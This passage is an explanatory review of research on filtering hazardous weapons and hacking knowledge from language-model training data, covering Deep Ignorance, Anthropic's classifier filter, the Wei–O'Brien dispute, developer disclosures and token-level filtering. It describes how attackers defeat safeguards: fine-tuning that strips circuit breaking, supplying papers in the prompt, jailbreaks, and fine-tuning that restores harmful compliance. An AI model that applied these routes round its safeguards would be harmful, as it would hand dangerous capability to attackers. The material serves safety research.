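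The download page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* gives scores for circuit breaking with and without filtering. Circuit breaking alone lowered the unfiltered model's scores to 29.5% on the robust subset and 29.1% on the fill-in questions. Adding it to the weak filter lowered the robust score from 34.0% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. The fill-in score stayed at 26.8%, and MMLU fell by about three points.

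However, every defence, including the combinations, failed when the researchers fine-tuned a model on the WMDP papers and then gave it the open-book test. Fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking, and the abstract then supplies the facts that the filter kept out. Someone with the relevant papers and the skill to fine-tune a model could therefore get past both safeguards.

### The attempt to teach false biology

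False beliefs might slow an attacker down even more than ignorance does. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the WMDP forget set in two ways. One version replaced advanced details with errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced nearly everything with a jumble of high school cell biology. They mixed these documents into the annealing data of models trained with the strong filter.

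Training on the false documents did not work. It may have slightly slowed the models' learning from the real papers in the multiple-choice test, but in most other tests it had no effect or made things worse. It often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the text made the models familiar with the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess. They also note that Claude had rewritten each document separately, so the errors did not form a consistent false account that a model could learn.

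A document can raise a model's WMDP score even after someone has deliberately made its account of the subject wrong. An attribution method that uses WMDP as its query might therefore rank such a document highly. The ranking would be correct about the document's effect on the score, but it would be wrong to conclude that the document had taught the model anything dangerous.

### Knowledge and behaviour

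Filtering seems to be much less effective against unwanted behaviour. Maini and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on data without toxic and harmful text. O'Brien and colleagues attacked this model and an unfiltered one to make them comply with harmful requests, and scored their compliance from 0 to 1. After fine-tuning, the two models were about equally compliant, with scores between 0.54 and 0.57. When the prompt contained examples of compliance, the filtered model complied more than the unfiltered one, scoring 0.85 against 0.67.

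O'Brien and colleagues speculate that complying with a request is a matter of style, which a model can pick up from a few examples, whereas a scientific fact is precise, and a model that has not read it in some form usually cannot produce it. They also suggest that such knowledge comes from a small part of the corpus, while a tendency to be rude or obliging could come from almost anywhere. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison involves two small models and different training data. If they are right, filtering can remove a hazardous skill to the extent that the skill depends on specific facts.

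### Which documents carried the knowledge

The experiment works well as a data ablation because the models shared a design, training budget and settings. The difference in their WMDP scores must therefore come from the data, apart from some noise between runs. Together, the documents that the filter removed had given the unfiltered model most of what the fill-in questions measure. Evo 2's developers could not show this for viruses because they had no comparison model.

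Two results give some evidence that the filtered models did not score lower simply because they had read less biology. The weak-filter model got extra science text in annealing to replace what the classifier had rejected, and its score still fell about as far. For another model, the classifier reviewed the flagged documents in both stages of training, so the documents it cleared went back into the pretraining data too. This model scored 25.7% on the fill-in questions, close to the strong-filter model's 24.4%, so the cleared documents probably contributed little of the knowledge.

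Researchers can use the released models to narrow down the source of the hazardous skill a little further. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model on data filtered by a much more lenient classifier, which rejected a document only if it was more likely than not to be hazardous.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Robust subset | Fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
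| None | 0% | 0% | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Lenient classifier | 0.94% | 2.02% | 38.02% | 29.37% |
| Strong filter | 8.42% | 9.36% | 35.37% | 24.44% |

The lenient filter removed about a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter but produced about three-fifths as large a drop in both scores. So the documents that look most hazardous mattered more, on average, than the others the strong filter removed. Those others also mattered, either because some contain facts missing from the first group or because they repeat facts found in it. Each filter was tested in only one run, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

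Before annealing, the unfiltered model already scored 36.1% on the fill-in questions, and the model with the strong filter scored 25.7%. Nearly all of the gap had opened during pretraining on ordinary web pages. Scientific papers made up more than a fifth of the annealing text, yet annealing hardly changed the unfiltered model's fill-in score. The papers may have contained relevant facts but added little if the model had already learned them from web pages. Testing this would require filtering the pretraining text and then annealing on unfiltered papers, and none of the released models was trained that way.

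These results don't show which documents give a model hazardous knowledge. The strong filter removed more than 40 million documents across the two stages, and the experiment measures only their total effect. The story about oil prices and a detailed virology paper were both removed, and the result would look the same whichever of them the model had learned from. A developer can use the filter without knowing which documents matter, but will discard a great deal of text that may have done no harm.

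In the 2026 version, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 80,000 documents with the highest classifier scores among those removed from the annealing data, using the same number of tokens as in an attack with the WMDP papers. The WMDP papers restored noticeably more of the missing knowledge, especially on the fill-in questions. The team take this as a sign that their main attack was demanding, which is reasonable, since the WMDP questions came from those papers. But it also means that the documents the classifier was most sure about were not an especially good source of that knowledge.

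## Anthropic's weapons filter and the dispute over its value, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) in August 2025, the same month as O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*. The Anthropic researchers removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a pretraining corpus and trained new models on the rest. Their filter had a smaller effect than the filters in *Deep Ignorance*, and Anthropic later decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological weapons.

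### Five kinds of classifier

Chen and colleagues scored each document for how hazardous it looked and removed every document that scored above a threshold. They compared five kinds of classifier for the scoring, some in more than one version.

| Classifier | How it scores a document | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| List of names | Measures how densely names related to weapons occur in the text | Least |
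| FastText | Combines values it has learned for words and word pairs | Very little |
| Fine-tuned model | A small language model that has trained on labelled examples | Moderate |
| Prompted model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which checks the text against written rules | High |
| Holdout loss | Compares how well two language models predict the text | High |

Holdout loss doesn't depend on anyone's description of a hazardous document. It compares an ordinary model with a "canary" model that has trained on text about weapons. If the canary predicts a document much better than the ordinary model does, the document probably resembles the text that the canary trained on. The score is a difference between two losses:

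holdout-loss score of z = L(z, ordinary model) − L(z, canary model)

Some invented figures show why the subtraction matters.

| Document | Loss, ordinary model | Loss, canary model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard software licence | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Poem | 3.9 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Paper on a dangerous pathogen | 2.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

Chen and colleagues made one canary by fine-tuning a model on hazardous documents. They made another by putting hazardous documents in the prompt of a model without refusal training. A canary's loss alone would make the software licence look most suspicious, but any language model predicts a standard licence well.

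Holdout loss is also the closest of these classifiers to data attribution. Suppose the canary takes one small training step, of size η, on a set of hazardous text D. Its loss on a document z then falls by about

η × ∇L(z, θ)ᵀ ∇L(D, θ)

TracIn uses the same product to estimate how much training on z lowers the loss on D. After a single small step, the canary would therefore rank documents much as TracIn would with D as the query. A real canary is trained for many steps, or for none if it is only prompted, so the two rankings match only loosely. Still, holdout loss partly reflects what a document would teach a model, not just the document's subject. Style can also distort it, because a canary trained on virology papers will predict a harmless virology paper better too.

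### Why the best classifier made the filter worse

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test the classifiers on, so they generated some with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version of Sonnet without refusal training wrote the harmful examples by answering questions from WMDP, and Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering chemistry and biology questions from MMLU.

They measured each classifier except the list of names by its F1 score. This combines precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags:

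F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, and the fine-tuned one came second, at 0.94. Running Sonnet on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so the small fine-tuned model scanned it. Chen and colleagues also tried pairing the fine-tuned classifier with the list of names, and following it with the prompted classifier as a second step.

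Adding the names made no consistent difference, perhaps because the fine-tuned classifier already caught most documents containing them. With the prompted classifier added, the filter no longer lowered the models' scores on weapons questions, which rose slightly.

Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, so a good score on the synthetic test may not mean good performance on real documents. They also suggest that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn to recognize it from labelled examples.

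The difference between real and synthetic documents probably matters, because in the test Sonnet was sorting answers it had written itself, to questions from two different exams. A real paper might discuss vaccine development for twenty pages and something dangerous for one paragraph. If the second step only reviews documents that the first has flagged, it can only clear some of them, and each wrongly cleared document puts hazardous text back into the corpus. This would explain why the filter stopped working but not why scores rose, though the rise was small and may have been noise.

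A high F1 score on a test set can also be a poor guide to performance on a real corpus, where hazardous text is rare. Suppose a classifier flags 96% of harmful documents and 4% of harmless ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, its F1 score is 0.96. If only 100 of 100,000 documents are harmful, the classifier flags 96 of them along with 3,996 harmless ones, and its F1 score falls below 0.05.

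Chen and colleagues read samples of the real data their classifiers had flagged and found that they matched the material they wanted to remove. This suggests good precision, but it doesn't show how much hazardous text the classifiers missed.

### The paired pretraining runs

Chen and colleagues measured the filter's effect by training models in pairs, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. In the models they call medium-sized, filtering lowered the WMDP score from 33.7% to 30.8% (each ±0.4 points).

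Anthropic's summary describes this as a 33% reduction, which refers to the margin over the 25% that a model would get by guessing:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

Filtering cut the model's margin above chance by one-third, though the raw score fell by only 2.9 points, or about 9%. Measuring from chance is sensible, but it makes the result less certain because a small error matters more when the margin is small. If the stated error ranges are standard errors, the reduction in the margin above chance could easily be anything from 28% to 39%.

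The same calculation works for O'Brien and colleagues' models.

| Filter | Test | Unfiltered score | Filtered score | Share of margin kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 67% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak | Robust subset | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong | Robust subset | 43.0% | 35.4% | 58% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, weak | Fill-in | 36.3% | 26.8% | 16% |
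| O'Brien and colleagues, strong | Fill-in | 36.3% | 24.4% | None |

O'Brien and colleagues' crude keyword list removed at least as much of the margin as Anthropic's much more precise classifier did, though the rows aren't strictly comparable because the models, questions and subjects differ. For removing knowledge, catching nearly all the relevant text may matter more than avoiding false positives.

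Chen and colleagues' unfiltered model also knew little to begin with. It scored well below what always choosing the longest answer gets on the biology questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can reduce a small amount of knowledge, but a more capable model could respond differently. WMDP also has no section on radiological or nuclear weapons, so the result doesn't show how the filter affected knowledge of those.

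Chen and colleagues found that filtering at the chosen threshold caused no significant drop in performance on prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, or MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. Mathematics scores were noisy, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. When the filter was too aggressive, chemistry and biology scores fell most, as one would expect for subjects close to the filtered material. Chen and colleagues chose the filter and its threshold using the same kinds of test results that they report, which tends to make the final figures look better than they should.

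They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the missing knowledge, or whether the model could use hazardous text in its prompt. They list both as future work, along with using influence functions to find the documents that most raise scores on tests of hazardous knowledge.

### Wei's case against relying on filtering

Some months later, Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X why the company had not chosen filtering to protect against chemical and biological weapons. He granted that filtering has an unusual advantage, because a model that knows little about a dangerous subject can't help with it, even if a user gets past its refusals (a "jailbreak") or someone steals its parameters.

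But Anthropic had found that removing only text directly about these weapons had relatively small effects on its models' capabilities. Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought more research could have improved those results, but probably only if the filter removed a very wide range of biology and chemistry. That would make the models much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not sure the lower risk would be worth the loss.

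Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models use tools to do their own research instead of relying on what they learned in training. Anthropic had tried to filter this kind of data too, but did not consider filtering enough assurance. The company preferred its Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that detect dangerous requests and answers while people use Claude. Anthropic can adapt the classifiers to other threats and update them when a new jailbreak appears, whereas a pretraining filter takes effect only when the developer trains a new model.

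The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* supports the point about tools, since filtering made little difference once the models had the relevant text. One participant in the discussion went further, arguing that even a perfect filter would leave a model able to look up the dangerous material, so the developer would still need monitoring, or training that stops the model from using what it finds. The participant concluded that a developer with either protection would not need the filter.

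This argument depends on how well the monitoring works. If a classifier sometimes misses a dangerous conversation, filtering still helps because the model has less hazardous knowledge. Monitoring also can't prevent misuse of stolen parameters, as Wei's own account of filtering's advantage implies.

### O'Brien's reply

Kyle O'Brien, first author on *Deep Ignorance*, replied in a personal capacity in 2026. He was glad that someone at a leading company had described its experience, but thought the account left out too much to count as evidence for or against filtering.

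He wanted to know how far the dangerous capabilities had fallen compared with harmless knowledge of related subjects. Wei had not said whether the filter was a simple list of banned terms or had several stages, or whether the tests were exams like WMDP or longer practical tasks that experts had designed. It was also unclear whether Anthropic had run the full experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones.

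O'Brien also asked what had replaced the removed text. In his team's experiments, he wrote, replacing flagged documents with extra general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. A developer that removes text without replacing it could conclude that filtering does too much harm to a model's scientific knowledge, when the harm comes partly from having less science in the corpus. Chen and colleagues kept the number of examples constant, but they don't report choosing the new text from subjects close to those of the removed documents.

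He also rejected the idea that everyone has to use the same model. A company could pretrain a model on filtered data and then make two versions. The first, for nearly all users, might have the biology knowledge of a first-year doctoral student. The second would be trained further on the removed text and offered only to people who register in advance, such as working biologists. This could avoid much of the trade-off if few people need the sensitive knowledge and the danger comes mainly from the general public.

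The proposal works only if a filtered model can learn the missing subject later. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning tests suggest that it can, but this also helps an attacker who has a copy of the parameters.

O'Brien's remaining argument was about open-weight models, whose developers can't rely on monitoring as Anthropic can. He argued that until these developers have safety training that resists tampering, they need ways to keep their models from learning hazardous knowledge.

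### What each side measured

Much of the disagreement concerns predictions.

| | Reported as a finding | Prediction or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Wei | Narrow filtering had small effects, and broader filtering had mixed results | Effective filtering would remove too much science; tools will make it less useful |
| O'Brien | Filtering brought a 6.9-billion-parameter model near chance on some WMDP tests without notably harming its school and college biology; replacement text limited the damage | Separate models would serve both scientists and the public; filtering can be made more precise |

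Wei gave no scores, model sizes or description of the filters, so outsiders can't judge how small the effects were or how hard Anthropic tried. O'Brien's results are public, but they come from small models and multiple-choice questions. His claim about replacement text also has less support than it seems to, because the weak filter in the main comparison both used replacement text and removed fewer documents than the strong filter. Either difference could explain why it lowered MMLU scores less.

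The findings are compatible. A small model may lose the facts that WMDP tests, while a much larger one trained without the same text may still give useful help by reasoning from ordinary science. Anthropic was judging whether its models could help someone make a weapon, and it is harder for a filter to prevent that than to lower an exam score.

Claude Opus 4 is the released model most relevant to the dispute. Anthropic released it in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with such weapons. According to another participant in the discussion, Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text from the training data to try to keep the model clearly below the threshold for those safeguards, but had not succeeded. This account is second-hand, and Chen and colleagues don't connect their experiment to any released model. If the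 account is right, the filter left enough capability for Anthropic to need other protections, but measuring the filter's effect would require a comparison with a version of Opus 4 trained on unfiltered data.

### O'Brien's later doubts

By autumn 2026 O'Brien had become more worried about how companies were using his results. He feared that they were treating filtering as a robust solution. He wrote that filtering alone was not enough to make an open-weight model safe, because an attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or put it in the prompt. He regretted that *Deep Ignorance* might have been too optimistic, and thought it should have stressed that filtering prevents learning but does not withstand a determined attacker.

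He also withdrew his team's suggestion that a model with a search tool adds little to what a person could find alone. He now thought that suggestion reflected the chatbots of 2025. He said he knew how to write code and still got enormous help from AI agents that ran his experiments day and night. By the same reasoning, an agent could be valuable to someone who already has the relevant papers.

This brings O'Brien closer to Wei's view of the limits of filtering, but they draw different conclusions. Wei can turn to monitoring, while O'Brien wants open-weight developers to invest in ways to stop a model from learning a dangerous subject after release, or from reasoning about it when text on the subject is in the prompt. He thinks the science for this is immature. A reader of his post questioned its premise because they had seen few open-weight developers say much about data filtering.

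### What developers disclose

In *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien and colleagues wrote that some companies reported filtering training data for safety but none described their methods, and gave OpenAI's first open-weight model since GPT-2 as their example. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in that model's documentation that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data. Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told the magazine that the large companies "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." She said they keep pretraining secret for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

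Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, from April 2026, lists filtering of training data among the company's protections. However, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the Muse Spark model's chemical and biological capabilities probably reached the company's "high risk" category before Meta applied safeguards. Filtering happens before a model is trained and assessed, so whatever Meta removed was presumably not enough to keep the model out of that category.

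In October 2026 Meta released an open-weight version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents additional safety training after pretraining as Meta's response to the particular risks of open weights. It also encourages developers to tune the model further, which can undo that safety training.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more specific about filtering. The company pretrained Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens. It removed duplicates, sexual content and some personal data, and plans to add filters for individual harms. Reflection AI's phrase "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" therefore need not mean a filter for weapons knowledge. The company relies mainly on later safety training to protect against harmful requests,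 and after that training Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of them in the company's tests.

The clearest measurement comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, and concerns hacking. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, by training its earlier model, Kimi K3, much further. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the annealing data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

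It then tested the released model against a version trained without the removals. Each had up to three attempts to build a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in real software. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's figures for two other open-weight models.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
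| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security data kept | 90.5% |

The removal cut the success rate by about a tenth. Without the security data, K3.1 Pro still kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the fully trained version had gained over Kimi K3, or about five-sixths of the improvement. O'Brien called the results weak. The results fit the idea that a skill such as hacking depends heavily on general methods, in this case programming, that a developer wants to keep. But Moonshot changed only the stages of training after pretraining, and in O'Brien and colleagues' biology experiment nearly all of the filter's effect came from pretraining.

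Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reported that the company told reporters it did not want to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures, the removal moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to just below it. Reflection AI uses a similar standard and rates Beam's risks as limited because they are no greater than those of comparable open-weight models. A developer can meet such a standard without reducing a hazardous skill to a low level, and the standard loosens each time someone releases a more capable model.

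## Removing words instead of documents, 2026

The filters built by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues kept or discarded whole documents. If one paragraph of a long article covers a dangerous subject, such a filter must either keep that paragraph or discard the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) instead removed individual tokens and kept the rest of each document. Neil Rathi works at Anthropic and Stanford, and Alec Radford, now independent, was the first author of the paper that introduced GPT-2.

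Earlier findings suggested that a few words can matter. GPT-2 learned some basic French from a corpus of English documents, apparently because a few of them quoted French phrases. Grosse and colleagues also found that influence can vary widely between tokens in the same document.

### Medicine as a stand-in

Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to show a measurable hazardous skill. Small models do badly on weapons questions even when their training data is unfiltered, so filtering could barely lower their scores. They therefore used medicine as the forget set and biology as the neighbouring knowledge to keep. Even on medical tests, their largest models did poorly after training on ordinary web text, so they switched to FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages.

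They defined medicine mostly by the topics in the exams they planned to use. Their definition included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology, but not epidemiology, psychology or non-medical genetics.

Medicine also takes up much more of the corpus than weapons knowledge. A document-level classifier marked 18% of FineWeb-Edu as medical, while the lenient classifier in *Deep Ignorance* rejected less than 1% of pretraining documents as hazardous. The experiment therefore tests removing a large and fairly distinct subject.

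### Labelling the tokens

A person or a language model can easily say whether a document is about medicine, but there was no ready source of labels for single tokens. Rathi and Radford made their own with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a language model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any one token. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject, such as health information. The procedure had five steps:

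1. Take an existing sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2, an open model from Google with 9 billion parameters, and have a language model describe each of its roughly 16,000 features.
2. Have another language model pick out the descriptions that concern medicine, and drop the unreliable ones. This left 600 features.
3. Label a token as medical if at least two of these features are far more active than usual (four standard deviations above their average).
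4. Label a neighbouring token as medical too if at least one of the features is active there at all, and repeat until the labels stop spreading. This catches the whole phrase "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.
5. Train a small classifier on these labels and run it over the corpus, which would cost far too much with Gemma itself.

The classifier combines two small language models, one that reads from left to right and one that reads from right to left. It needs the text on both sides of a word because a term like "virus" could belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford pretrained the final version on a mixture that was half medical papers, and its F1 score on web pages was 0.894. ModernBERT-large, a general-purpose model with 395 million parameters, scored 0.812, lower than an early version of the classifier with 122 million parameters. These scores measure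 agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of handling the flagged tokens. Both leave those tokens out of the training loss, which is averaged over the other tokens.

Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the text, so the model can still use them as context for predicting the words that follow. Removal replaces each flagged token with a meaningless placeholder. Masking keeps the sentences readable, but a model may still learn something about a medical word if the word helps it predict the next one.

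### Less biology lost for the same medicine

Rathi and Radford compared token filters with document filters by training 521-million-parameter models on corpora with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. They measured each model's loss on medical papers and on biology papers. When the two kinds of filter raised the medical loss equally, the model trained with the token filter had the lower biology loss.

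This is because many documents mix medical text with other text. Only half of the tokens in the documents flagged by the document classifier were medical, so removing those documents also discarded an equal amount of other text. Only 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, which means that roughly 59% contained some but escaped the document filter.

The way Rathi and Radford cleaned the test papers probably favours the token filter. They removed unrelated tokens using the same autoencoder method that had produced the classifier's training labels, so the medical loss mostly counts the kind of token the filter was built to find.

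### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models at sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and expressed the filter's effect as a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of compute C reaches a certain loss on medical text. An unfiltered model would have reached that loss with a smaller amount, C₀. Then

compute slowdown = C / C₀

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. The table applies these figures to models trained with 21,000 units of compute. Its losses are invented, based on the assumption that an unfiltered model's loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05.

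| Filter | Loss on medical text | Compute an unfiltered model needs for that loss | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 21,000 | 1 |
| Document filtering | 2.96 | 700 | 30 |
| Token removal | 3.89 | 3 | 7,000 |

Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in loss corresponds to a very large ratio of compute. In this example, token removal raises the loss by 56%. The slowdown describes only how inefficiently a model learns medicine from filtered text, so it doesn't mean that someone would need 7,000 times as much compute to restore the model's medical knowledge.

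The 7,000-fold figure is also uncertain. Rathi and Radford increased the amount of text in proportion to the size of the model, so compute grew with roughly the square of the number of parameters. Their smallest model would have used about 1/900 of the compute of their largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown is outside that range, so the estimate seems to depend on extending the trend for unfiltered models below the smallest one they trained.

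Both filters became more effective as the models grew, because medical loss fell more slowly with extra compute in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones. If this trend continued, filtering would work better on the large models that developers worry about than on the small ones that researchers can afford to test.

### Exams and health questions

A masked model was never trained to predict medical words, so it would have a high loss on them even if it had learned what they mean. Rathi and Radford therefore tested their largest models on medical exam questions. With either kind of filter, the models scored near chance on questions from Indian entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. The token filters lowered scores further than the document filter on the US questions and on the medical parts of MMLU.

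Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology questions but had no visible effect on scores in other sciences or in subjects outside science. Token and document filtering preserved the knowledge they were supposed to spare about equally well, so the advantage of token filtering on exams was that it removed more medical knowledge.

The difference between the filters was clearer when the models answered common health questions in their own words. Token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, as judged by another language model, and document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the unfiltered model described contaminated food. The model with document filtering still connected it with food poisoning but got the details wrong. The model with masked tokens gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

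Many of these answers were false but sounded confident, and others were barely coherent. A company would also have to train such a model to decline questions on the missing subject before offering it to the public.

### Putting the medicine back

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until their loss on such text matched the unfiltered model's. They compared the filters with RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's activations on forget text. At the largest size, recovery took 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, 3 times as many after masking, and 13 times as many after token removal. RMU had raised the medical loss about three times as high as token removal, but most of that increase disappeared after a couple of fine-tuning steps.

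RMU's disadvantage grew with model size. For all the models, restoration took a smaller share of pretraining compute as size increased, and that share fell fastest for models with RMU.

A thirteenfold increase can still leave a small total. When Glarou and Jaggi repeated the task, their largest filtered model matched the unfiltered one's loss after fine-tuning on about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of a novel. It can't have learned much medicine from so little text. Fine-tuning also teaches a model the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which the unfiltered model had seldom seen in its web pages, so the filtered model can match the loss well before it matches the knowledge. The test may therefore understate how much the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack is more informative here because they measured recovery with exam questions.

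### When the labels are wrong

Labels for a hazardous subject would probably be worse than those for medicine, because fewer people can judge the text. Rathi and Radford simulated worse labels by flipping some of their classifier's decisions at random. The classifier already disagreed with 11% of the autoencoder's labels, and flipping 5% of its decisions would raise that to about 15%. Small increases like this made the filter much less effective, though additional errors mattered less once there were many.

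Random errors let through scattered words from every medical topic. A real classifier is more likely to miss the same kinds of text repeatedly, such as descriptions of an unusual technique or papers in another language, so it could leave nearly all the text on one topic in the corpus. This experiment can't show how harmful that would be.

A developer with a poor classifier can lower its threshold so that it flags more tokens. Suppose this removes 99% of the medical tokens and 40% of the others from the training data. A larger model can learn more from the same text, so it can make up for the missing 40% much more easily than for the missing 99%.

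Rathi and Radford found this pattern in models of up to 521 million parameters. With heavier filtering, larger models came closer to knowing little medicine while still predicting other text well. But the filtering raised the loss on other text at every model size, and a developer would need more compute to make up for it. The researchers acknowledge that very large models might learn an unwanted skill from the few passages that a filter misses.

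Rathi and Radford also trained token classifiers on coarser labels, giving every token the label of its whole sentence or document. These classifiers made only slightly worse filters. In another test, they used small, inaccurate classifiers to label the training data for larger ones. The larger token classifier was more accurate than the small one that labeled its data, but the larger document classifier was less accurate. These results are encouraging for hazardous subjects, where a developer may have no suitable autoencoder features and only a few documents that experts have checked.

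The filter was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered. This may help explain why Moonshot's removal of security data, which began only after pretraining, had such a small effect.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

One worry about filtering is that a model might need to know a subject to recognise and refuse requests about it. Earlier experiments with toxic text, such as insults and slurs, gave this worry some support.

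*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained with toxicity filters of different strengths. The models with the heaviest filtering generated the least toxic text but were the worst at identifying toxicity. The model that identified it best was trained with an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) added posts from the online forum 4chan to the training data of billion-parameter models. These models were more toxic at first but easier to correct. The researchers corrected them by steering, which shifts a model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity. They also tried preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones.

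| Training data | No correction | Weak steering | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean web text | 41.4 | 36.3 | 38.9 |
| With 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 16.3 | 27.5 |

The benefit depended on the method. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers lowered the 4chan model's score only to 37.6, compared with 39.3 for the clean model. Adding toxic data beyond 10% made steering less effective again.

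Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with harmful requests in *Safety Pretraining*. They gave their models safety training and then fine-tuned them on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken such training. Afterwards, a model pretrained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while one pretrained only on the text rated safest complied with 43.8%.

Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests, then tested them on new examples of both. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary requests. This surprised the researchers, who had expected filtering to make refusals harder to teach as well. The model with masked tokens refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model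 with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

They attribute the difference from the older findings to what each model has to distinguish. Toxic text consists largely of words that also occur elsewhere, so a model has to judge how someone is using them. After token removal, nearly all medical words are unfamiliar, so the model only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. This would also explain why document filtering did poorly, since it leaves many medical words in the remaining documents.

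Rathi and Radford found further support for this account by training simple classifiers on the models' activations. The classifiers could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in filtered models as in unfiltered ones. But in small models with token filtering, they were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all questions on the missing subject, but would struggle to make it refuse questions on one part and answer those on another.

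I would expect the benefit to be smaller for weapons knowledge.

A paper on a dangerous pathogen shares most of its vocabulary with papers on vaccines. If a filter leaves the vaccine papers in, the model will still learn the words, and refusal will again depend on how someone uses them, as with toxic text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise says that some toxic text can make models safer, but that filtering can still be useful for keeping a model ignorant of a particular technical topic.

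### Text about medicine and text that teaches it

The classifier detects text containing medical knowledge, which Rathi and Radford acknowledge is not always the text that gives a model medical skill. They argue that the two match closely enough in practice, citing the large slowdowns as evidence.

That is convincing for medical facts, but the tests measure little else. A model can do well on exam questions and common health questions mostly by recalling facts, and text that states a medical fact is usually recognisable as medical. A token filter, like a document filter, would keep the ordinary text from which models seem to learn general methods of reasoning.

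Rathi and Radford suggest choosing what to remove by its estimated influence on the skill. *Bergson* (2026) has since tried this with tokens and biosecurity questions. Choosing by influence may not work better than using a subject classifier. In the fine-tuning experiments described in the Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, researchers removed the 10% of documents that attribution methods ranked highest for a behaviour. For every behaviour except refusal, this worked no better than removing documents at random.

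## Using the flagged text instead of discarding it, 2024 to 2026

O'Brien and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, built filters that stop a model from learning the text that a classifier flags, but the model still learns from hazardous text that the classifier misses. Researchers have since proposed three ways to keep the flagged text in training and control what the model learns from it. Gradient routing stores the knowledge in parameters that the developer later deletes. Token Inoculation ties hazardous answers to a marker that only the developer's servers supply. DETER trains the model to predict the flagged text badly.

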